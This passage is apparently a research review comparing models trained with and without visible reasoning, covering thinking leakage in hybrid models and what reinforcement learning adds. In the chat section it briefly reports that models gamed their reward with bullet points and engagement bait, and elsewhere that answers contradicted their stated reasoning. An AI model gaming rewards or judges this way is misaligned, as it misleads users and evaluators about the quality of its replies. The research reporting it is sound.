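| Algorithmic puzzles, not in training | 24.8% | 28.0% | 29.4% |
| General mathematics with images | 64.6% | 61.2% | 59.1% |
| Competition mathematics with images | 21.7% | 22.0% | 18.1% |

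On the visual puzzles, the model trained with thinking scored 14 points lower than the one trained to answer directly. Removing the reasoning at test time recovered about 10 of those points, so most of the harm came from the reasoning text itself and the rest from training. In mathematics, training with thinking made the model better even when it answered directly.

Finding the object that a phrase describes is an exception among the visual tasks. After 600 training steps, the thinking and direct models scored about the same on the kind of data used in training, at about 91% on one of the three collections. On a different collection, the thinking model scored 63.1% and the direct model 61.8%. The direct model had been behind by almost four points after 100 steps, so longer training might have eliminated the difference.

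Model size mattered most in mathematics. The two-billion-parameter model did better without thinking on the general mathematics test (48.8% against 44.9%), though not on the competition problems. Much of its reasoning was trivial, such as a sentence stating which class a photo showed. When the researchers let models choose whether to think, each settled on either always or never thinking for a given task. The small model never thought, even in mathematics, while the larger one thought about mathematics and spatial questions but not puzzles.

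### Reasoning that the answer ignores

The larger model's reasoning was more substantial, but its answers sometimes contradicted that reasoning. Asked how many rugs were in a picture, the model described two rugs and then gave the correct answer, one. In a puzzle, it worked out the correct number, 7, but answered 5. When the reasoning and the final answer disagreed, the answer was right much more often than the reasoning's conclusion, but less often than the model's answers overall. The reward checked only the format and the final answer, so training didn't directly reward consistency between the reasoning and the answer.

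Li and colleagues then had the model answer first and explain afterwards, so the reasoning couldn't influence the answer. On spatial questions, the small model scored 70.4% with reasoning first, 73.7% with reasoning afterwards and 76.8% with no reasoning. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025), a model gradually began answering first during RL, although its reasoning was supposed to inform its answer.

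*Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tracked this kind of disconnection during training. Four models with two to seven billion parameters were shown photographs cut into two shuffled pieces and asked how the pieces were originally arranged. They were trained on this task with GRPO, with and without thinking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from chance accuracy to 97.8% with thinking and 98.9% without. On three pieces in a row, it scored 61.7% with thinking and 65.9% without, compared with 50% for guessing. On four pieces in a square, both versions scored about 15%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

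The researchers also gave the models four other visual tests, which included spatial questions and counting vehicles.

| Average over the four tests | Thinking, before and after | Direct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6% → 72.0% | 80.0% → 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.6% → 60.9% | 69.6% → 73.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 53.9% → 60.0% | 66.2% → 67.7% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 43.4% → 56.7% | 61.1% → 71.0% |

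Three of the four models improved more when trained with thinking than without it. But after training, every thinking model still scored lower than the same model had before training when it answered directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the thinking models' gains are superficial because these models learned to ignore their reasoning. If poor reasoning had been lowering a model's score, the model could improve a lot by ignoring it, without learning anything new about images.

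Their measurements support this. They used GPT-4.1 to check whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B's reasoning agreed with its answers, and found that agreement fell during training as accuracy rose. InternVL's thinking often shrank until it contained only the answer.

The direct models had one advantage in this comparison, because they trained for 2,000 steps and the thinking models for 1,000. Counting also strongly affects the averages. Without it, the trained seven-billion-parameter thinking model averaged 74.0% and the untrained direct one 75.8%, a much smaller gap than in the table.

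### How much reasoning, and what kind

In a more recent study, *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) asked five open models, without further training, to identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. Prompting the models to reason lowered each one's average accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which the paper attributes to the length of the reasoning. All five models did better on pets with reasoning, by 2 to 10 points, although the paper describes the loss as consistent across the image collections.

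They then used RL to reward one model for keeping its thinking within a set length range. Accuracy fell as they raised the range from 0–20 characters to 60–80. Eighty characters is about a dozen words, so even the longest range allowed only roughly one sentence, and the results don't show how a long, careful comparison would affect accuracy. Poor reasoning may not be the whole problem, though, because SFT on reasoning written by the stronger GPT-4o also did worse than SFT on answers alone.

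He, Geng and Peng (2026), in *Fine-R1*, got the opposite result with more structured reasoning. Their model describes the image, lists the most likely categories, compares them and then chooses. It learned this procedure through SFT on 404 checked examples, and then RL taught it to respond differently to similar-looking categories. With three billion parameters, it beat direct RL by 10.05 points on categories it hadn't trained on. The SFT stage and the new RL method could account for much of that lead, but the result shows that a model can reason before classifying and still recognise new categories well.

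Researchers from the same laboratory nevertheless chose direct answering for a related task, classifying plants and animals at several levels from order down to species. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) reports that with direct RL, the share of plants that Qwen3-VL-2B classified correctly at every level rose from 6.5% to 9.2%. Aligning the model's internal features with those of a specialised biology model raised it further, to 12.8%.

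They cite Li and colleagues to justify leaving out thinking, but they didn't train a version with thinking for comparison. Their results therefore show that direct RL can work on this task, but not that thinking would have been worse. They also tested the method on insects, many believed to be new to science. The printed baseline scores for known and new insects are identical, so the size of the improvement on the new ones is uncertain.

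### Choosing the next step on a phone

In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after SFT, on operating a phone, which requires reading the screen and keeping track of a task. The model answered correctly both with and without thinking in 52.1% of cases, and only without thinking in another 14.5%.

After RL, the model chose the right type of action 74% of the time with thinking and 58% without, so the earlier figures don't show that it can do without thinking. Many steps can be easy enough to need no reasoning while others depend on it.

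The advantage was smaller in unfamiliar kinds of app, at least after SFT. The table shows average results for the three kinds that were not in training. To count as exact, an action must also have the right details, such as where to tap.

| After SFT | Thinking | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Right type of action, familiar tasks | 67% | 39% |
| Right type of action, new kinds of app | 56% | 48% |
| Exact action, familiar tasks | 12% | 11% |
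| Exact action, new kinds of app | 15% | 16% |

Thinking helped the model choose the right type of action but made almost no difference to whether it got the whole action right. Scores for the whole action were low with and without thinking, so they are weak evidence about capable agents. RL with thinking raised these scores to between 50% and 65%, but the researchers don't report comparable out-of-domain scores for direct RL.

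Their own method teaches a model to skip thinking when it isn't needed. They blanked out half of the reasoning in the SFT examples, then used RL to reward whichever mode worked. The resulting agent performed as well as the one that always thought, in both familiar and new apps, while producing about a quarter as much output. *ThinkWise* (2026) has the same aim for a wider range of visual problems.

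### Writing a reply

The clearest evidence in favour of thinking comes from chat. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models with seven or eight billion parameters on about 7,500 prompts from real users. Such prompts have no single correct reply, so a reward model trained on people's preferences scored each reply, but not the reasoning before it.

Every thinking model had a direct counterpart with the same starting network, prompts and reward. Most pairs began with SFT on replies from Google's Gemini, and the researchers removed the reasoning from the direct model's examples. These pairs are much more closely matched than those in most of the experiments above, although each model was still tested only in the mode it had trained in.

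The table gives computed averages over the four pairs that had SFT first. The chat score combines three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100.

| Test | Direct, before RL | Thinking, before RL | Direct, after RL | Thinking, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13.7 | 17.7 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| Creative writing | 70.3 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Little-known facts | 24.9 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
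| Following precise instructions | 19.3 | 21.2 | 18.9 | 19.9 |
| General knowledge | 64.2 | 63.6 | 69.7 | 67.6 |

In chat, thinking led by 4.0 points before RL and 5.7 points after it, so most of the advantage was already there. RL didn't increase the advantage on any test outside chat. It halved the lead on following instructions, reduced the lead on creative writing from 3.3 points to 1.3, and widened the deficit on general knowledge. Thinking seems to have become more useful only for the kind of prompt used in training.

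The choice of reward model affected how much general knowledge the model retained. When Bhaskar and colleagues used a newer reward model with Llama-3.1-8B, chat scores rose, but general knowledge scores fell from 61.1% to 47.7% with thinking and from 59.7% to 55.6% without. This doesn't fit their conclusion that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat.

Language models also judged the chat benchmarks, so the thinking models could have learned to please judges without writing better replies. Both kinds of model learned tricks from the reward. The direct models overused surface features such as bullet points, and the thinking models used subtler tricks such as bait for further engagement. But in a separate evaluation, people also preferred a thinking model's replies to those of its direct counterpart.

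### Why chat differs from classification

Model size doesn't explain the contrast, because the chat models were about as large as the bigger image models. The way reasoning was rewarded doesn't explain it either, because the reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning in either case. The image models did also earn points for putting their reasoning in the required format.

The need to plan is a more likely explanation. Writing an essay outline means fitting many parts together, which takes more planning than choosing a label for an image. After RL, the best chat model listed the user's constraints, grouped ideas into themes, and went back to revise earlier parts of its plan. When the researchers trained Llama without SFT first, its thinking grew longer during RL, whereas the thinking of models trained to classify images usually got shorter. *GenCLS++* (2025) found that reasoning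 didn't seem to help with classifying text either, so the difficulty of describing images in words can't be the whole explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the chat models saw good reasoning before RL, as *Fine-R1* did and Li and colleagues' models didn't. Bhaskar and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the full explanation. In the two pairs trained without SFT, the thinking model still scored higher in chat, by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen.

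The scoring may matter too, because a reward model can score a slightly better reply slightly higher, so a small improvement in planning can affect training. A right-or-wrong reward for a label doesn't reflect such an improvement unless it changes the answer. In their work on naming aircraft, flowers, cars and pets, Zhu and colleagues added graded scores for nearly correct answers to the right-or-wrong reward. But their method also rewarded short reasoning, so it doesn't test whether graded scores make longer thinking worthwhile.

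Learning to reason about one kind of problem did not ensure good replies to another. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 19.9 on chat and creative writing, while Bhaskar and colleagues' thinking model of the same size averaged 46.8. Their chat training also gave thinking models no substantial advantage over models that answered directly on a standard mathematics test.

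## Models trained with their thinking switched off

A comparison between thinking and direct answering works only if the direct model answers without working through the problem first. Li and colleagues' image classification experiment ensured this by rewarding only responses that gave the class name and nothing else. In mathematics, the grader usually checks only the final answer, so the direct model can still write pages of working before it.

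Many researchers now train hybrid models with thinking switched off and describe the results as gains without thinking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that RL led such models to reason more and more in their visible answers, and that much of their improvement depended on this. This makes them poor controls for thinking models, because the comparison will tend to understate how much reasoning helps.

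### The empty thinking block

The models in this study belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the large models to reason at length, then used supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models learned both modes by imitating the large ones.

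Chat software puts each question into a template before the model reads it. With thinking on, the template stops where the model's turn begins, and the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and an answer. With thinking off, the template adds both markers itself, with only blank lines between them, and the model continues from there. This empty block is four tokens long. Both modes use the same model.

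This setting supplies a finished thinking block but doesn't limit what the model writes afterwards, although Qwen's documentation says it will "strictly prevent the model from generating thinking content". Qwen later released separate thinking and non-thinking models, but models that combine both modes remain common. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists several that use a setting to switch between them, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

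### Working without searching

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled in the thinking section of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in advance, so that it went straight to its answer. On formal theorem proving, the model did about as well as it did with thinking and used less than a third of the tokens. On most other tests, it did worse with a single attempt but caught up when it had many attempts and only one had to be correct.

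When the researchers limited both modes to about 700 tokens on a mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. Such a tight limit favours the non-thinking mode, because a thinking model has to stop partway through its exploration and guess. With around 3,500 tokens, the thinking mode scored higher on single attempts.

The non-thinking responses still contained a step-by-step solution. Ma and colleagues removed the search that normally comes before the solution, in which the model tries approaches, backtracks and checks itself. Their result shows that models can often do without that search, but it provides little evidence about how they perform without writing out any steps.

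Later work found that some of the search returns too. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of Qwen3's non-thinking responses. The judge may have counted ordinary working as reasoning, so this figure alone doesn't show that the model was searching. In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model only on non-thinking examples and another on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples, then tested both without thinking on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

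| Training examples | Accuracy without thinking | Average tokens | Words such as "wait", all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking only | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Thinking and non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

With thinking on, the second model scored 86.1%. Thinking therefore seems to add about 9 points compared with the same model with thinking off, but 33 compared with the model that never saw a thinking example. The larger figure also includes whatever else the second model learned from the thinking examples, and neither figure measures only the effect of reasoning at test time. On a harder competition, the leak was much smaller, and both models scored 5% or less without thinking.

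### What RL did to the non-thinking mode

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO on mathematics problems, always with the empty block in place. They tested the models on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per response.

RL raised the 8B model's accuracy without thinking from 0.17 to 0.43. Before RL, the model scored 0.74 with thinking on, so training closed a little under half of the gap between the two modes. The responses also changed.

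| Without thinking, before and after RL | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
| Activation shift | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

Reflection words are terms such as "wait" and "let me check". With thinking on, the original models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and about 120 to 130 reflection words, so the trained models had moved only part of the way toward those levels.

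The think win rate measures how much a response resembles the original model's thinking. The original model reads the response twice, once after the thinking prompt and once after the non-thinking prompt, and assigns a probability to each token. The response's score is

score = average over tokens of [log *p*(token | thinking prompt) − log *p*(token | non-thinking prompt)]

A token with a probability of 0.26 after the first prompt and 0.24 after the second contributes 0.08. That is also roughly how far apart the 8B model's thinking and non-thinking texts are in average score. The win rate then compares new responses with the original model's non-thinking ones:

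win rate = P(new score > old score) + ½ P(equal scores)

The win rate is 50% before training by construction. It counts how often the new response wins and ignores the margin, so 94% doesn't mean that the responses are 94% of the way to thinking. Responses with 13 reflection words can beat responses with one almost every time and still look very unlike a text with 120.

The activation shift looks inside the network. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it reads. Let *h* be their average at a middle layer over a fixed set of responses. The researchers calculated

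**v** = *h*(original, thinking prompt) − *h*(original, non-thinking prompt)

**d** = *h*(trained, non-thinking prompt) − *h*(original, non-thinking prompt)

shift = (**d** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

Here **v** points from the non-thinking mode to the thinking mode, and **d** is the change that RL made. Suppose there were only two activations, with **v** = (2, 0) and **d** = (1, 1). The shift would be 2/4, or 0.5, so RL would have moved the network halfway towards thinking. It would also have moved the network just as far sideways, which the shift doesn't measure. The real 8B model was close to this example, with a shift of 0.56 and a sideways movement of 0.58 on the same scale, so RL had clearly done something besides moving the network towards thinking.

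### Three ways to test the cause

Models might learn a new way of solving problems that only resembles their old thinking, so Zhu and colleagues intervened in the network in three ways.

The first experiment enlarged the change that RL had made to the model's weights. If RL turns *W* into *W* + Δ*W*, one can test *W* + *c*Δ*W* with *c* above 1 without further training. These results are for the 8B model with its thinking off.

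| *c* | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Finished within the limit | Wrote a closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 90% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 82% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 | 34% | 41% |

The most striking result, in the last column, is that the enlarged models often wrote a marker closing the thinking block, even though the template had already closed it. The original model never did this in 1,260 non-thinking responses. The marker typically came 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. There would be no reason for a newly learned method of solving problems to produce this marker, so the update very probably points towards the old thinking mode.

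Accuracy never exceeded thinking mode's 0.74, which fits the idea that RL was reusing an existing ability. But 18% of the responses at *c* = 3 ran out of tokens, so the token limit may have lowered accuracy. The researchers also explored values of *c* on the same 90 problems they used for the reported results. A model with a tripled update isn't the model RL produced, so this test can't measure how much of the ordinary gain came from leakage.

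The second intervention does address the ordinary gain. At each layer, where activations have thousands of dimensions, the researchers found eight directions that separate the original 8B model's two modes. As the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's activations for the same text. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244. The original model scored 0.189 in this experiment, so the swap removed 0.167 of the 0.222 gain, or 75%. Responses also shortened from 7,000 tokens to 4,200.

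| Eight directions swapped | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain given to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Those that separate the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Those with the most variation overall | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

The reverse swap, in the last column, put the trained model's activations into the original model and gave it half of the gain. The controls had much weaker effects, so the result doesn't come just from disturbing the network. It is good evidence that most of the 8B model's gain depends on activations that distinguish thinking from non-thinking. The exact share is uncertain because each condition had only 180 responses. The researchers also didn't repeat the swap on the smaller models. The result doesn't rule out learning, either. If RL had taught the model a better way to check its work, that skill might use the same eight directions, and the swap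 would remove it too.

The third intervention examined how the empty block signals to the network that thinking is off. The block can affect later text only through attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. About 90% of the heads gave the block almost no attention. When the researchers cut off access to it for the 5% of heads that attended to it most, the original 8B model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved the activations 3% of the way.

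They then copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original. In the 8B model, copying a single head reproduced 44% of RL's activation shift, and that head was among those that attend most to the empty block. This suggests that RL weakened the influence of the "off" signal. However, the models only read the beginnings of recorded responses and generated no text, so the test explains a change in activations but doesn't show how much these heads affect accuracy.

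### Why the reward favours leakage

The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, yet it pushed the models towards thinking. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training problems from the original 8B model and scored them using GRPO's scoring method. Among responses to the same problem, the correct ones resembled thinking slightly more than the wrong ones, by three percentile points on average.

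One update based on these responses moved the activations towards thinking by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the advantages among the responses to each problem, the activations moved by −0.0022. The first shift is small, but training makes many such updates. A likely explanation is that a model is more often right when it checks its work, so rewarding right answers also rewards checking. If so, a control that does little reasoning at first can come to do more during training, even though nobody has rewarded reasoning directly.

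### How much of the gain is leakage?

A separate audit found a large but somewhat smaller share. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from another developer, with thinking off. They used RL, SFT on reasoning, and a method in which a model learns from its own earlier version. They then moved each trained model's activations back along a single direction, by as far as training had shifted them. This removed 42% to 79% of the gain in the nine saved models that had improved and moved towards thinking. The share was around half for those trained with RL.

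Two other saved models had become less accurate and moved away from thinking. The same correction pushed them towards thinking, and their accuracy rose. This is a strong check for damage from the intervention, which would have lowered accuracy in both cases. The audit's estimates are also steadier than those from Zhu and colleagues' swaps because it used 16 responses to each of 120 problems.

Both studies also contain evidence that training did more than switch thinking back on. Zhu and colleagues pushed the original 8B model towards thinking, without training it, until it wrote about as many reflection words as the RL model. It scored 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the RL model. Liu and Honavar found that, for each point of accuracy gained, models pushed in this way wrote 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reflection words as trained models did. RL may have taught the models to reason more efficiently,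 which would save money for anyone who pays by the token. To test this, Liu and Honavar recommend comparing trained models with the original model in thinking mode at several token limits.

### What a clean control requires

The simplest way to keep a model from reasoning in its response is to leave no room for it. If the answer is a label or a move in a game, the experimenter can reward only outputs that contain nothing else. Mathematics usually needs some working, so the experimenter has to set a length limit and decide how much working a direct answer can include. Zhu and colleagues allowed the 8B model 8,000 tokens during training, about three times the length of its original responses, which left plenty of room for reasoning to leak into the response.

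A single length limit on non-thinking responses doesn't work well for all problems, because thinking about an easy problem can take fewer tokens than writing a plain solution to a hard one. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a separate limit for each problem, at twice the average length of the solutions the model wrote after thinking. If those solutions averaged 400 tokens, the limit would be 800. Longer non-thinking responses lost points even if they were correct. By the researchers' measure, fewer than 10% of the resulting non-thinking responses contained thinking. In an earlier model trained without such a limit, responses classed as non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 11,976 for thinking responses.

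The experimenter also needs to check the visible answers for reasoning, and counting reflection words isn't enough. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens on AIME problems with thinking off but used only 0.17 reflection words per response. Word lists also transfer poorly between models. Liu and Honavar found that MiniCPM's thinking used words such as "notice" and "suppose" much more than Qwen3's usual "wait" and "hmm". Response length, word counts and a judge's reading of a sample can each catch cases that the others miss.

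Choosing a model with no thinking mode doesn't solve the problem, because it may still write very long answers. *Path-Lock Expert* reports that one such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote almost 10,000 tokens per AIME problem and solved 63% of them, while the hybrid Qwen3-4B solved 23% with its thinking off.

Finally, experimenters should test models with thinking on and off, before and after training. *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used RL to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to decide when to think. These are the model's average scores on five mathematics tests.

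| | Standard prompt | Thinking block closed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 48.6%, 10,633 tokens | 37.5%, 2,528 tokens |
| After RL | 52.1%, 5,408 tokens | 50.9%, 4,722 tokens |

The first row shows an 11-point gap between the two modes when they were still distinct. The gap of about one point in the second row may understate the benefit of thinking. By then, the two modes produced outputs of nearly the same length, and the researchers acknowledge that the model can put its reasoning after the closing marker.

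These precautions also matter for interpreting some of the experiments on finished models. Gong and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3's thinking had mixed effects on its answers to questions about beliefs. If Qwen3 also reasoned in its visible answers with thinking off, they were partly comparing two kinds of reasoning. Where thinking clearly helped, such visible reasoning can't explain the difference, because it would have made the difference smaller.

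Both leakage studies trained and tested models on mathematics and never changed the environment, so it is unknown whether leaked reasoning makes a model more robust to changes such as a king in the card game becoming worth 13. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a hybrid model on the original card rule with thinking off, one with a strict length limit and one without, and then testing both under the new rule with thinking on and off.

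## What reinforcement learning changes, and how far the gains carry

RL seems to have improved Qwen3's non-thinking mode largely by bringing back reasoning the model could already do. Researchers disagree about how typical this is. Some think RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while others think it can also add new ones. If RL has only made a model more reliable, what the model can do in a changed environment still depends on what it could do there before RL.

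For small models and short training runs, most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the model already has, though longer training seems to add some new ones. The gains carry over well to harder tasks of the same kind, but less well to other subjects and environments. In nearly all of this research, every model reasons before answering and only the training varies, so the results can't show whether reasoning makes learning more robust.

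### One attempt and many

Much of the dispute goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues tested open models on mathematics, code and questions about images, before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

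This can happen if RL improves a model on problems it often solves but removes its rare successes on others. Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The table shows the average pass@k over both problems.

| Invented example | Starting model | After RL |
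|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 25.5% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 55% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

GRPO could plausibly have this effect. If it samples eight attempts per problem, the starting model will fail all eight on the second problem about 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group. Updates for the first problem change the same network, so they may remove the model's rare successes on the second.

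In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher before RL training than after it when given 128 attempts per problem.

With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the responses to the school mathematics problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one response contained correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are even less likely in code, which has to pass a set of tests, and the pattern there was the same.

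Yue and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the RL models' reasoning was already within the starting model's range. They measured how likely the starting model was to produce the RL model's responses, but only on two problems. They also count a model as having an ability if it succeeds once in a few hundred attempts, but for a user who can't tell which attempt is right, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 90% is as useful as a new ability.

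*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's ability if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this would include almost every problem, because a model gives every token at least a tiny probability. A practical test therefore needs a finite number of attempts, and that number can determine which model scores higher.

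### Finishing, reliability and new problems

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined what produces the gain on single attempts. Yang compared 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the thinking models they had started from. Every model made eight attempts at each problem under several token limits. An attempt that reaches the limit without an answer scores zero, so

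score = share of attempts that finish × share of finished attempts that are right

A model that finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right scores 30%. If RL raises the finishing share to 90% and half of the finished attempts are still right, the score rises to 45%. Yang calls this kind of gain "finishing", and calls a gain from getting a larger share of finished attempts right "reliability". A third kind, "reach", comes from problems that the RL model solved but the starting model finished eight times and got wrong each time. Yang subtracts the problems for which the reverse is true, because a model can fail eight times by chance on a problem it is able to solve.

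At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. The starting models mostly needed more tokens. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, their score rose from 44% to 80% when Yang gave them 64,000 tokens, passing the RL models' 68%.

When Yang used each RL model's own training limit, the result depended on how often the starting model had run out of tokens there.

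| Average change on physics problems, in points | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four models whose starting model often ran out | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| The other sixteen | +0.2 | +3.2 |

Reach added only 0.3 points on average, and at most 2.1 on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved and confirmed just five as new. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts.

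These physics results are also evidence of transfer. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and physics made up at most about 1% of the training data for nearly every model whose developers described the mix. Reliability on physics still rose in all 16 models in the second row. But some of that rise may come from how the models presented their answers. In a sample of 40 problems that the RL model got right more often, 12 of its wins were due to the form of the answer or the way the checker graded it.

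Reach is a strict measure because it excludes problems that the starting model never solved if any of its eight attempts ran out of tokens. These problems account for between a tenth and a third of the gain, and the starting models solved fewer than half of them even with 64,000 tokens. The starting models had also been trained on the output of stronger reasoning models, which broadened what they could do and may have left less for RL to add.

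### Choosing a method and improving it

It is usually hard to tell what RL added because nobody knows which methods the model had already learned. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this problem by inventing an unfamiliar arithmetic. They gave the numbers from 0 to 10 random new names and made counting return to 0 after 10, so 7 + 5 is 1. In some problems the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result, and in others it gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting number.

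A model can work forwards, applying the operations in order, or backwards, undoing them one at a time from the end. Either method can find the result or the original number, but working forwards is simpler for the result and working backwards is simpler for the original number. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B one method or both, on problems with two to five operations. They then trained the models with RL and tested them on problems with six to nine operations.

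| Accuracy with six to nine operations | Backward method only | Forward method only | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| After RL on two to five operations | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| After RL on six to nine operations | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

After SFT, the model that could use both methods picked between them at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it learned to match the method to the problem, which explains most of its improvement. The other models didn't learn a second method from RL. The backward model's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0% in finding original numbers but stayed at about 12% in finding results.

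The rise to 96.0% shows that RL can also improve a method the model already has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that this requires RL problems harder than those used in SFT. However, their test problems were the same length as the harder RL problems, which favoured the models trained on those. The single-method models also had little to learn from the easier problems, because they already solved nearly all the short problems that suited their method, and GRPO gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group succeeds.

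RL was similarly limited in helping the model combine skills. It extended the model's ability from problems with two linked parts to problems with three to five, but only if the SFT examples included two-part problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with another team's finding that RL can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately.

### Changes inside the network and in the text

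In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the same features inside a small Qwen model through RL training. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into parts that people can often interpret. RL mainly strengthened features related to arithmetic symbols and layout, such as the breaks between steps, and weakened features for the objects and units in a problem.

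The researchers graded answers in two ways. The strict grade required both the right answer and the markers the model was supposed to put around it, while the lenient grade ignored the markers. They added the strengthened features to the starting model's activations without training it. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%, but lenient accuracy changed much less. Most of the early gain from RL therefore came from formatting answers as the strict grade required.

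But over another 2,000 training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain. This doesn't show that the model could solve new kinds of problem. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The starting model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, changed the text instead of the activations. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its RL-trained version, they used the RL model's token. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

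The starting model could evidently write most of a good solution, but this doesn't show that it already had the whole skill, because the RL model supplied the token wherever the two models' choices differed. These few tokens also nearly doubled the length of the responses, so they affected much of what the starting model wrote next.

### Signs of new ability

The best-known evidence that RL can add abilities comes from ProRL, which trained a model for much longer than usual. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that long training enabled the model to solve some problems that the starting model had failed even after many attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes steady gains of this kind on some hard coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but a plateau on others.

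Yang also tested ProRL v2, a later version trained for 3,000 steps on data that included some physics. It accounted for two of the five physics problems that were confirmed as new. Its reach would rise to 6.7 points if Yang counted problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes ran out of tokens on. But training length hardly predicted reach across the models Yang tested, so the choice of data may matter as much.

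RL may add more for agents. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks in three rounds of RL. After training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best score in 16. This is a large improvement, but Yue and colleagues' starting models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake their RL-trained versions, so KARL's starting model might also overtake the trained agent if given more than 16.

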